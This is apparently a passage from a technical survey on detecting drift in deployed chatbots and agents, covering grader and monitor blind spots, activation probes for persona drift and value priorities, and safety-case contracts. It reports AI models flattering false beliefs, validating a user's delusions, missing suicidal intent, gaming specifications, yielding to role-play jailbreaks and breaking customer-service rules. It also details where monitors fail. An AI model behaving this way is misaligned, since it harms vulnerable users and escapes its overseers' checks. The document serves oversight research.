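A grader's average score hides large differences between commitments. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 replies, half showing misbehaviour and half benign replies to the same requests. The monitors missed open violations of safety rules or permissions least often. They often missed sycophancy and bias but rarely raised false alarms about them. Results for specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in its task, varied widely between monitors.

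Asking the monitor to quote evidence reduced misses for safety violations but greatly increased false alarms. It helped little with sycophancy, perhaps because there is often no single sentence to quote. Yang and colleagues created their sycophancy cases by adding a cue that made a model abandon a correct answer, a narrower behaviour than flattery in ordinary conversation. Still, the pattern is a concern for the worked example, where the commitment at risk is of a kind that monitors tend to miss.

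A grader's accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models were generally poor at identifying safety problems in advice on regulated subjects such as finance, and better with explicit harms such as violence. A grader validated on small talk may therefore become unreliable if users start asking the chatbot about pensions instead.

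Sometimes a grader detects a problem but its scoring scheme has no category for it. In *Catching One in Five*, a 2026 study of graders for customer transactions, the scheme had no category for 15 of 30 confirmed defect patterns. The missing categories included safety and error recovery. Better recognition would not have closed this gap, but an operator can look for it by reading the grader's free-text comments as well as its scores.

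The model and its guard can also fail on the same inputs. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that every monitor tested caught a smaller share of the harmful requests a model answered than of those it refused, although a catch prevents harm only for the answered ones. Both the model and the guards relied partly on how openly a request stated its purpose. A monitor's recall on a standard set of harmful requests therefore probably overstates its recall on actual violations. If drift brings more requests that mislead both the model and the guard, violations rise and recall falls at the same time.

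### Monitoring drift near known harms

Operators can watch for changes close to known harms as well as for drift in the traffic as a whole. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a small classifier that labels online comments as toxic or not. The system raises an alarm when any of its monitors crosses a threshold.

The global monitor computes a Jensen–Shannon distance between the character sequences in old and new comments. The others track attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, how toxic it rates the comments, and the share of all comments that are toxic but missed. In one test, the new comments came from a later period on the same platform. In the other, they came from DynaHate, a separate collection of hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. These were the main results:

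| Monitor | Needs human labels | Threshold | Later comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global drift | No | 0.30 | 0.078 | 0.280 |
| Rise in rate of identity attacks | Yes | 0.005 | 0.033 (alarm) | Not available |
| Rise in uncertainty | No | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.219 (alarm) |
| Rise in average toxicity probability | No | 0.03 | −0.001 | 0.141 (alarm) |
| Rise in share of toxic comments missed | Yes | 0.005 | 0.012 (alarm) | 0.131 (alarm) |

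The global monitor never raised an alarm, while the others detected both shifts. In the first test, the identity monitor also showed what kind of harm had become more common, which a global alarm cannot do.

The strength of this evidence depends on the thresholds. Xin and colleagues set the global threshold by hand, and a value of 0.25 would have flagged DynaHate. They report no false-alarm rates on unshifted comments, even though running several monitors at once produces more false alarms.

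On the later comments, only monitors that depended on human labels raised an alarm, and none of those that used just the text or the classifier's output did. Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could use delayed reviews or disagreement between models instead of immediate labels, but they did not test either.

After an alarm, the system retrains the classifier on 800 examples, chosen mostly from those it probably misclassified. This raised recall from 84.5 to 87.8 percent on the later comments and from 71.1 to 85.2 percent on DynaHate. Retraining on a random balanced sample gave 85.0 and 81.7 percent, but the comparison is doubtful because the published figures for the later comments are inconsistent. The share of comments missed should equal (1 − recall) × the toxic share of the test set. The figures therefore imply that half of the test set was toxic for one method and a third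 for the other, although both should have been tested on the same comments.

DriftGuard classifies users' messages rather than a chatbot's replies, and it makes only one kind of decision. To adapt it, an operator would need a set of monitors for each commitment. For crisis referral, these might track how often users show signs of crisis, how uncertain the grader is about those conversations, and how many missed referrals human reviewers find.

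### Fresh human labels from the new slice

A grader's own confidence is a poor substitute for those reviewers because it can stay high when accuracy falls. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) perturbed a toxicity classifier's input embeddings until its accuracy was close to chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72 percent of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. The experiment simulated a change in the underlying model, not input drift, but DriftGuard's uncertainty monitor also hardly changed on the later comments, even as the classifier missed more of the toxic ones.

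Human labels used to check a grader have to cover the replies it passed as well as those it flagged. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated safety judges with thousands of human labels and found that the judges often performed close to chance when the model, the attack or the subject changed. However, people labelled only outputs that a first judge had flagged as harmful, so the audit gives evidence about false alarms but cannot show how many harmful outputs that judge missed.

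An operator who reads only flagged replies could badly underestimate how often the model fails. Suppose the model flatters a false belief in 4 percent of 10,000 support conversations, and the grader's recall has fallen from 90 percent to 20 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The grader flags about 90 replies, and reviewers confirm 80 of them. Most of the flags are correct, but the grader has missed another 320 violations. A random sample of 300 passed replies would contain about ten of these, compared with about one if recall had stayed at 90 percent.

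Human labels have errors too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if an operator treats a reviewer's label as the truth, the grader's calculated recall measures only agreement with that reviewer. If the grader and the reviewer both overlook subtle flattery, the grader will seem better than it is. Having a second person label part of the sample would reveal some of the reviewer's errors, but not those that both people make.

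Adding more automated graders helps less, because they tend to make the same mistakes, as SpecEval's judges may have done with CPR instructions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models gave about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 5.1 percent of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

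### Correcting each commitment separately

Once reviewers have measured a grader's recall and false-alarm rate, the operator can correct the measured violation rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard formula from medical testing. Applied to violations, it is

corrected rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f).

In the first example, the grader flagged about 0.435 percent of replies after the drift. With the recall measured before the drift, the formula gives

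(0.435% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001) ≈ 0.37%,

which still hides the rise. With the new recall of 30 percent, it gives the true 1.12 percent.

Lee and colleagues show that the formula remains valid when the violation rate changes, whereas several other corrections become biased. But they assume that the grader still flags violations and compliant replies at the same rates as before. Input drift can change those rates, so the operator needs to estimate s and f on the new traffic, preferably for each slice. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) likewise combines a few expensive labels with many cheap ones and treats both sets as random samples, a condition that last year's labels would not meet.

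When a grader's recall has collapsed, it is better to use the human labels directly. Lee and colleagues' variance formula implies that, in the support slice, correcting a grader with 20 percent recall gives an estimate with about five times the variance of the reviewers' count, no matter how many replies the grader labels. With 90 percent recall, the corrected estimate would have about a seventh of the variance of the reviewers' count. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human preferences between chatbot replies and found that human labels alone were more precise than any of the corrected judges. On an easier benchmark, a corrected judge did better.

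Some commitments need less grading because software can check them. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of a task, first counts violations it can verify mechanically and uses a language model only for the remaining cases. It applies the correction formula to the model's verdicts but treats the result as a secondary check. An operator could also compare a chatbot's claims about its tools with the tool log. That comparison would have caught the invented playlist, which the guard in MOOD would almost certainly have missed.

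Each commitment also needs its own threshold. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested guard models on 15 categories of unsafe content and concluded that different threats need different decision boundaries, which a single guard struggles to combine. An operator would set each threshold using labelled replies from the new slice, much as Leong recalibrated drift alarms on mixed traffic. Human labels are expensive, so it makes sense to begin with the commitments that the new slice exposes most.

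Changing the threshold won't fix a grader whose scores barely distinguish violations from compliant replies. The operator has to rewrite the grader's instructions or retrain it, and then recheck it on the other commitments. When Yang and colleagues trained a small monitor to recognise insecure code, its miss rate on that code fell from 59 percent to zero, but it then missed 86 percent of specification gaming in coding tasks.

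## Reading early signs of risk from the model's internal activations

Graders and guard models judge text, but a monitor can also read the deployed model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token. The model computes these numbers anyway, so reading them takes little extra compute, and the monitor can take some readings before the reply begins. The Mahalanobis detectors described earlier use activations only to measure how unusual an input is. Other methods look for a direction in the activations that tracks a particular trait or priority.

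To find a direction, researchers collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, and subtract the average activations:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

If v is scaled to length 1, h · v gives the position along v of a new reply with average activation h. An operator could average these positions in each slice of traffic to see which kinds of input move the model along this direction. If a slice that moves the model this way then grew, the operator would have a reason to check certain commitments before anyone had graded a reply.

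### Distance from the assistant persona

Developers train a model to answer as a helpful assistant, but it can also play other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that separates the two in three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with five system prompts for each. The model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, and a judge model picked out the replies in which it had fully taken on the role. Averaging the activations over those replies gave one vector per role. The model then answered the same questions under neutral instructions or none, and the researchers subtracted:

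assistant axis = average activation in ordinary replies − average of the role vectors.

Lu and colleagues tested which conversations move a model along this axis by having other language models play the user in four domains, with 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each domain. The models stayed close to the assistant end in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This held for all three models tested and all three simulated users. The researchers call this movement persona drift. It is a change inside the model, which input drift may cause.

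The latest user message mattered most for a reply's position on the axis. A simple regression on an embedding of that message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept the models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands that the models reflect on their own nature moved them away from it. But if the text of a message predicts the position this well, the axis may partly measure topic. A monitor could then report rising risk when traffic moves from coding to emotional support, even if the model handles both equally well.

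Lu and colleagues used different conversations to test whether position predicts harm. They combined the 275 roles with ten unrelated questions to make 2,750 opening turns, and followed each with 440 harmful requests. The position of the first reply correlated with the share of harmful second replies at 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so it accounted for 15 to 27 percent of the variation. Replies near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones. Further out, the role also mattered, and the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel even though the two are about equally far from the assistant.

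These tests don't show how often a therapy conversation ends in a broken commitment, because they used role-play instructions and openly harmful requests. The evidence that conversations can end this way is a handful of examples. In one, Qwen told a simulated user with growing delusions, "You're touching the edges of something real". In another, Llama failed to recognise signs of suicidal intent. The replies improved when the researchers replayed these conversations and stopped the activations from falling below a set position on the axis. The same intervention cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering scores on capability tests. This suggests that a low position on the axis helps to cause the harm.

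In the earlier worked example, the axis would probably have identified the right slice, emotional support. It would not have singled out flattery, because the same movement along the axis could also lead to missed crisis referrals or encouragement to rely on the chatbot. The axis gives one number per slice, with no separate number for each commitment.

### Persona drift in coding sessions

In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found persona drift in long coding sessions, although coding looks safe on the evidence above. They collected 57 real sessions with coding agents. At chosen points they copied the conversation, asked the model a short personal question in the copy, such as its favourite programming language, then discarded the copy so the question could not affect the session. A judge model scored each answer from 0, for a personal claim with no hedging, to 3, for a fully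 assistant-like reply. The drift gap is the average score after meaningless filler text of the same length, minus the average score after the real session. On one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30.

Session length doesn't fit the data as an explanation, even though Lu and colleagues stopped at 15 turns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after one agent step. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had gaps of 0.68 and 0.80 by step 25, or about three user turns at this session's average pace. When Ding and colleagues ran Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the gap was already there at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards.

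Differences between models explain more. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of −0.03, consistent with its steady position in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations. Recent models vary just as widely. In tests added in September 2026, the gap was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Fable 5.1 and 0.01 for GPT-6. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, also found that when copies of one model debate each other, their replies settle into a region characteristic of that model. Qwen3 32B is a problem for this explanation because it stayed near the assistant end in Lu and colleagues' coding conversations, but had an average gap of 0.47 in Ding and colleagues' sessions and drifted in every one.

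The remaining difference is what the researchers measured. Lu and colleagues read the activations while the model was helping with code. Ding and colleagues interrupted the coding to ask the model about itself, and similar questions moved models along the axis in the first study. A model could write code as an ordinary assistant and still name a favourite language when asked.

The two measures can also diverge within one model. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen's activations back along the assistant axis, to and beyond their position without the coding session, but the judge's score did not recover. They tried only one layer and a few strengths, so another intervention might have worked. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a similar result for fine-tuning, which moved Qwen3 32B away from the assistant end of the axis. Limiting that movement did not change the behaviour under study.

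The judge-based measure has a weakness too, because its results depend on which judge is used. For Sonnet 5, the average gap was +0.17 with the main judge and −0.12 with another, though the ranking of models changed less between judges.

Naming a favourite language doesn't break a rule in most products, but Ding and colleagues also tested a format rule that could matter to an operator, requiring the model to output one command with no preamble or markdown. For Haiku 4.5, compliance was 53 points lower after the real sessions than after filler. For Opus 4.1, whose persona score had hardly changed, it was about 18 points lower. Models from other developers mostly kept to the format, although several had drifted. The persona score would therefore have been a poor guide to which models broke this rule.

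### Reading which of two values will win

Many commitments are about which of two values takes priority, for instance that a model should be honest even when a falsehood would please the user. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tried to read such priorities from activations. They wrote requests in which two values conflict. In one, a user wants a five-star review of a café they have never visited, so honesty conflicts with helpfulness. A system prompt stated which value should take priority. A judge model scored how well the reply preserved each value from 0 to 100, and a reply broke the rule if the lower-priority value scored clearly higher.

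For each pair of values, Che and Wu fitted a direction that predicts the difference between the two scores. They then found an axis that these directions share and gave each value i a number λ_i on it. If z is the position of the activations on the shared axis, the priority margin between values i and j is

m_ij = (λ_i − λ_j) × z.

A positive margin predicts that value i will win. Because each value has its own number, the margin between honesty and privacy can be estimated from other pairs that include one of them, without any graded examples of that conflict. An operator who adds a new priority rule could in principle start monitoring it the same day.

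Che and Wu measured accuracy with AUROC, the same statistic as Opoku and Banahene's AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For pairs without any graded examples, it averaged 0.69 to 0.81 across five small open models. Readings that also used graded examples of the pair in question did better. These are the ranges for three value pairs in three sizes of Qwen2.5, next to a simple classifier that saw the same text:

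| When and where the monitor reads | Activations | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reply starts | 0.79–0.88 | 0.68–0.70 |
| After five tokens of the reply | 0.83–0.89 | 0.75–0.79 |
| After the full reply | 0.87–0.92 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Before the reply starts, on requests with no stated priority | 0.73–0.79 | 0.47–0.54 |

Reading activations has the largest advantage over the text classifier before the reply starts. At that point the text classifier does no better than a predictor that uses only which value the system prompt put first, which scored 0.69 to 0.72. Once the full reply exists, the advantage is small, and an operator who can wait could use a grader instead.

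The last row is the main evidence that the readings transfer. Che and Wu trained them on requests with a stated priority and applied them unchanged to requests without one. The result is encouraging, but the change was in the system prompt. The researchers wrote all the requests, and the test requests were of the same kind as the training ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the readings would work on new topics or with new users.

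A monitor with an AUROC of 0.85 is also of limited use when violations are rare. Suppose the scores of violations and compliant replies follow normal distributions with equal spread, and an operator sets the threshold to flag 1 percent of compliant replies. The monitor then catches about 20 percent of violations. In 10,000 replies with 36 violations, it flags about 107 replies, 7 of them correctly. If violations rise to 112, it flags about 121. The readings could help an operator choose which replies to grade, but the increase in violations would be hard to detect from the number of flags.

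The readings were weaker when both values were protective, such as fairness and privacy. An earlier version had fewer value pairs, and only one linked privacy to the rest. In that version, the predicted direction for honesty against privacy was wrong in 88 percent of resampled data sets for the largest Qwen model, though adding more pairs helped. A reversed direction is worse than an uninformative one, because the monitor would show the commitment getting safer as violations rose.

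The formula also limits how well we can rank commitments by risk, because every pair at a given layer uses the same z. If new traffic changes z, all the margins move together, in proportions set in advance by the λ values, so z acts almost like a single alarm for all the commitments. A second shared axis could separate the pairs, but it hardly improved the predictions in Che and Wu's tests.

The method also needs the two conflicting values as input, because it can't identify them from the request. A language model that labels conversations with the rules that apply to them could supply the pair.

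### Access to activations and directions that change their meaning

An operator who rents a model through an API usually can't see its activations and has to rely on the developer to read them. Operators who run open models can collect activations themselves, but this takes some engineering because serving software processes pieces of many conversations in one batch. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes a library that tracks which activations belong to which request and passes them to a monitor, which operators have to supply.

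Developers already use such monitors. The findings in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) informed those now running in Google's Gemini. The paper reports that activation classifiers trained on short inputs did poorly on long ones, and that varied training data and better designs helped.

A direction can also change its meaning within a single conversation, which is a more basic problem. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to yes/no questions. They then replayed a scripted conversation about chakras in which the model ends up describing itself as a god. The readings for basic science questions mostly stayed the same, but those for questions about the subject of the conversation reversed,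 so false answers were on the "true" side.

The reversal happened even though Lampinen and colleagues fitted the direction on prompts designed to make it more robust. The reversal was weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of the model and almost absent in a 4-billion one, so larger models may be harder to monitor this way. The study covers only a few conversations, and stories that were clearly fiction had much less effect. Still, a monitor for flattery that relied on this direction would fail in the conversations where the model has started to go along with the user's false belief.

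Language can cause a similar failure. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the assistant axis for Qwen3 32B in 31 languages. The axes from two separate English runs had a cosine similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. The Spanish axis scored 0.91 against the English one, and the Swahili axis only 0.38. In all 30 other languages, the model's ordinary replies fell below the threshold set on English data. An operator whose traffic moved towards Swahili would therefore see apparent persona drift in normal conversations.

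Part of that movement may reflect real risk, because harmful requests succeed more often in languages with little training data. A separate baseline for each language would remove the false alarms, but it might also hide real violations, as the extra Swahili examples in MOOD might. The operator therefore has to grade some replies in each language.

*Latent Undertow* (2026) shows that a typo sharply changes the model's activations at the affected token, which can break a classifier that reads only that token. The change fades within a few tokens, so reading the activations slightly later fixes the problem.

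Some activation readings remain useful when inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) trained a classifier on activations to detect when a model had mixed up facts stated in its prompt. Without retraining, the classifier still detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did on all six models tested when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material changed. That task has a clear right answer in the prompt, which flattery and missed referrals often lack. For those, an operator would have to grade a sample from each new slice and check that violations and compliant replies still fall on the expected sides of the direction.

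## Linking each commitment to the assumptions it depends on

Every test of a commitment takes place under certain conditions, such as short conversations in English with working tools, and its result is good evidence only while those conditions hold. Before any drift occurs, an operator can record the conditions for each commitment and start monitoring them. A change in the traffic will usually break some of these conditions and leave others intact. The operator can then keep the old test results for now where a commitment's conditions still hold, and review the other commitments. Safety engineers already work this way on aircraft and self-driving cars.

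### Claims and indicators in safety engineering

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers usually draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims supporting it, and test results and other evidence at the bottom. In a dynamic safety case, engineers use data from the deployed system to find parts of the argument that no longer hold, and then revise them.

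UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires safety performance indicators for this purpose. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator belongs to a particular claim and compares a measured quantity with a threshold. When the quantity crosses the threshold, engineers treat the claim as false and look for the cause. In the meantime, they might slow the vehicles, keep them out of an area or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet.

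Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, while leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, give warning before serious harm. Under UL 4600, lagging indicators alone are not enough. For a chatbot, the violation rate is a lagging indicator because it rises only after the model breaks the commitment. The share of conversations that fall outside the tested conditions is a leading indicator.

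A claim can also fail while its indicator looks normal, because an indicator catches only some of the ways a claim can fail. Large safety cases also contain too many claims to monitor them all. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators that monitor the other indicators. One records every loss that had no earlier warning from the lower levels of the safety case. A cluster of such losses would show that the engineers had been measuring the wrong things.

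*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) links indicators to assumptions and evidence as well as to claims. Its example is an aircraft that taxis itself, using a camera and a neural network to follow the centre line. The target is at most one sideways departure from the runway per million taxi operations. The paper sets a separate limit of one departure per 100,000 operations on a wet runway at dusk, with low visibility and no crosswind, conditions that account for a tenth of all operations. A language model's operator could set limits for slices of traffic in the same way, but would have to divide the total allowance carefully, because one departure per 100,000 in a tenth of operations already uses up the allowance for all of them.

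Denney and Pai focus mainly on practical drift, in which people loosen safety measures to improve performance and nothing bad happens at first. For example, an airport might let aircraft stray further from the centre line in good weather to get them off the runway sooner. After months without an accident, the looser practice looks safe, though the risk has risen. Denney and Pai note that a broken link shows which part of an argument may be invalid but not how much the risk has changed, so they calculate that change with a separate risk model. The corresponding step for a commitment is to grade new replies.

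OpenAI has begun working towards safety cases, mainly for severe risks. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star" and gives early guidelines for reinforcement learning runs, covering technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes sandboxes, alignment tests, blocking safeguards and monitoring from training through to deployment. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, covers catastrophic and systemic risks. Such monitoring becomes a safety performance indicator only when a safety case ties it to a particular claim. A commitment against flattery would need its own claim, stating the conditions under which the commitment was tested.

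### Matching a change to the instruction it breaks

The closest working example of such a map for AI systems covers skills, which are documents that tell an AI agent how to do a task, such as deploying a website. A skill can stop working when a web address or software package changes. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes SkillGuard, a system that identifies which instruction a change has broken.

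SkillGuard first turns the skill into a list of contracts. Each contract records a value, its type (such as a package version), its role and the passage it appears in. The role is operational if the skill depends on the value and incidental otherwise. For example, version 2.1 of a package is operational if the skill tells the agent to install it, but incidental if it appears only in a comment. SkillGuard ignores incidental values from then on.

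A recorded change also has a type, together with an old value, a new value and a source. SkillGuard reports a violation when

contract is operational AND types are compatible AND values match.

The contract's value matches the change's old value if they are identical, if one contains the other, or if they share two meaningful words. One shared word is enough under a rule specific to the type. The order of the steps matters because ordinary monitoring checks every address and version it finds, then raises an alarm for each one that has changed, even in comments and examples.

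Fan and colleagues compared SkillGuard with several alternatives on changes they already knew about:

| Method | Changes detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing old and new text | 30% | 0% |
| Checking every value, with no contracts | 30% | 40% |
| Extracting contracts in one pass | 45% | 0% |
| SkillGuard with the best language model | 76% | 0% |
| Running the skill in a complete environment | 100% | 0% |

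SkillGuard also raised no false alarms on 599 test cases in which nothing important had changed. In 250 of these, a real value had changed but the skill didn't depend on it. The detection rate is less certain, because the best result, 32 changes detected, comes from a test of only 42, and the rate with other language models was between 24 and 62 percent.

In a more realistic trial, SkillGuard had no list of changes and had to check 49 real skills against live sources such as package registries. Twenty-two were out of date. SkillGuard flagged 14 skills, including 12 of these, and missed the other 10. Fan and colleagues later concluded that the two apparent false alarms were real changes too, but kept the original figures as their main result.

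Giving a model the exact contract that had broken also helped it repair skills. It fixed 25 of 32 skills in one attempt, compared with 2 of 20 when it was told only that "the skill is stale". With a plain description of the change, it fixed 12 of 20, and the difference between this result and the result with the contract could be due to chance. Most of the benefit may therefore come from knowing what changed.

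SkillGuard monitors the software around an agent, not users' requests, but an operator could still use the same record format for commitments. For the commitment to reply in the user's language, the type would be language, the value would be the list of tested languages, and the evidence would be the test report. The role is difficult to fill in because an operator can usually tell from a skill's text whether a version number matters, but can't tell from the wording of a rule against flattery whether conversation length matters.

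### Separate verdicts for each rule

Contracts can also describe an agent's behaviour. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which splits each rule into an assumption about the agent's environment and a guarantee about its actions. The environment includes tool results, user input and permissions, while the actions include tool calls and the values passed in them.

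After every action, ContrAgent gives each contract one of three verdicts. The contract is idle if its assumption can no longer hold. It fails if the assumption might still hold but the agent has irreversibly broken the guarantee. Otherwise it is active, and the agent may still have something to do. For example, a contract might require approval before any refund and limit refunds to $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, the contract fails and ContrAgent blocks the call. This contract's assumption is always true, so the contract can never become idle.

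In ContrAgent, once a contract's assumption fails, the agent has no obligation under it and the contract counts as satisfied. In a safety case, a failed assumption removes the evidence for a commitment, but the commitment still applies. For example, a model tested only in short conversations must still avoid flattery in long ones. An operator who borrows ContrAgent's format should therefore keep two lists for each rule, one of the situations where the rule applies and one of the conditions under which it has been tested. When a condition on the second list no longer holds, the operator should test the rule again.

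Because ContrAgent checks every contract separately, its report identifies the rule, the action and which half of the contract failed. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded customer-service conversations and checked them against 37 rules from written policies. Claude 3.7 and o4-mini broke different rules and would need different corrections. Claude 3.7 broke one rule in 97 to 99 percent of the tasks it had otherwise completed successfully, by writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. In the telecoms tasks, o4-mini's typical violation was acting before looking up the customer's data usage, which it did in 46 percent of successful runs.

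A combined score would lose this information. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, describe a framework that also separates starting conditions from rules, but its drift score merges two measurements:

drift = 0.6 × share of rules broken + 0.4 × change in the agent's actions.

The second term is a distance between the agent's recent mix of actions and its mix in a compliant session. The score is 0.12 if the agent breaks a fifth of its rules while its mix of actions stays the same, and also if it breaks none but the mix moves by 0.3.

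Contracts worked well when ContrAgent supervised live agents with written procedures in seven areas, including banking and healthcare. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, ContrAgent raised the share of forbidden tasks that were correctly refused from 32 to 98 percent, while success on permitted tasks fell only from 91 to 90 percent. Having a second language model check every call also led to 98 percent correct refusals, but success on permitted tasks fell to 24 percent. Putting the procedures in the agent's prompt led to 94 percent correct refusals with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 45 percent with a weaker agent. ContrAgent still reached 98 percent with the weaker agent because its verdicts do not depend on the model.

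### Rules about the order of events

Many commitments concern sequences of events. For example, an assistant must not say it has saved a file until the save has succeeded. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses a method called TRAC to check such rules, which are expressed in linear temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

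TRAC divides the work in two. A labeller, which can be a language model, reads each step of the conversation and decides which simple statements are true, such as "the save succeeded" or "the assistant claims to have saved the file". A fixed procedure then rewrites the rule to state what the rest of the conversation must satisfy. For the file rule, there are three possibilities at each step:

- If the save succeeds, the rule becomes "true" and TRAC reports it as satisfied.
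- If the assistant claims success first, the rule becomes "false" and TRAC reports a violation.
- If neither happens, the rule stays as it was.

TRAC also records the steps that changed the rule, so an operator can see where the violation happened. Each rule stays separate, so adding a new one doesn't require rebuilding the others. Some rules can remain undecided indefinitely. For example, if a rule requires every valid invoice to be paid eventually, an unpaid invoice is never proof of a violation, because it could still be paid later. ContrAgent settles such cases when the session ends.

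Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on agents that planned deliveries, cooked in a text game and carried out simulated science experiments. Even with a small language model as the labeller, TRAC matched or outperformed much larger models that judged whole transcripts on their own. The large models became less accurate as the relevant events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew. Long conversations could therefore make a language model less reliable as a judge, as well as affecting the model being judged.

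The comparison somewhat favours TRAC, because Alamdari and colleagues generated the correct answers by running the same procedure with perfect labels. The comparison therefore tests the labeller, but not whether the formal rule captures what its author meant. Their proof that TRAC's verdicts are correct also assumes a labeller that makes no mistakes. Crisis referral is easy to write as "whenever a user expresses suicidal intent, the next reply gives a crisis line". But if new users express that intent in ways the labeller misses, TRAC will report no violations.

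### Three commitments and one drift

The chatbot from the earlier worked example can show how the map would work for input drift. Its operator writes down one tested condition for each of the three commitments, with a limit and a way to measure it. All the figures are invented:

| Commitment | Tested condition | Limit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false claims about tool use | Tools rarely fail | At most 3% of tool calls return an error | 1.8% | 1.9% |
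| No flattery of false beliefs | Emotional support is rare | At most 5% of traffic | 2% | **22%** |
| Reply in the user's language | Users write in the 12 tested languages | At least 98% of messages | 99.2% | 99.1% |

The drift breaks one condition, so the operator re-examines the commitment on flattery and leaves the other two alone. The map is correct in this case because flattery is the only one of the three violations that becomes more common.

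The limit of 5 percent comes from old test results. Suppose the operator will tolerate flattery in 0.5 percent of replies. If support conversations take up a share s of traffic and displace coding, the expected rate is

0.2% × (0.72 − s) + 0.5% × 0.28 + 4% × s.

This reaches 0.5 percent when s is about 5.7 percent, which the operator rounds down to 5 percent. In a sample of 200 recent conversations labelled by topic, about 44 would be on emotional support, compared with 10 at the limit, so the change is easy to see before anyone grades a reply. The operator can then grade about 2,000 replies for flattery alone instead of checking them against every commitment. Until the grading is finished, the chatbot could pass support conversations to a more cautious model.

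Once a condition is broken, the old results are no longer evidence that the model keeps or breaks the commitment. The model may still keep it. For example, it may handle emotional support better than before if the new users are different, and it may write good replies in a thirteenth language. UL 4600 is stricter because its indicators test the claims themselves.

The reverse error is more dangerous. Suppose support grows only to 5 percent of traffic, but half of those conversations are now long, and the model flatters users more often in long conversations. The flattery rate is then about 0.57 percent, which is more than the operator will tolerate, but the table still shows every condition intact. Conversation length belongs in the table too, but the operator can add it only if they know it affects flattery.

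Practical drift can also occur. An operator who gets no complaints after support passes 5 percent might raise the limit to 8 percent and later to 12. At 12 percent, the expected rate of flattery is 0.74 percent, about twice the original rate. Users rarely complain about flattery, so a lack of complaints is a poor reason to raise the limit.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

The map from commitments to assumptions is most precise for rules about tools and formats. Software can usually detect whether a tool returned an error or a reply is in the right format, and the conditions that matter are often visible in the instructions. Even so, in one breakdown SkillGuard detected all eight changes to web addresses and version numbers but only three of five changes to the structure of data, which skills often describe in ordinary prose or show in examples.

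ContrAgent can miss violations when its contracts lack the relevant rule. It detected about 75 percent of the violations in 5,435 recorded conversations where an agent had broken a customer-service procedure. Xiao and colleagues then corrected any errors in its most important reading, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, but detection rose by only 0.3 percentage points. They attribute the violations it still missed to gaps in the contracts.

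For honesty and sycophancy, it is harder to know which conditions to record. Flattery may depend on the topic, the length of the conversation, the user's tone or something nobody has thought of. *Chunky Post-Training* suggests that formatting could matter to honesty, though few people would list it as an assumption. Even a sensible entry can be wrong. An operator relying on evidence from Lu and colleagues might have recorded coding as a safe setting for the assistant persona, but Ding and colleagues later found persona drift in long coding sessions.

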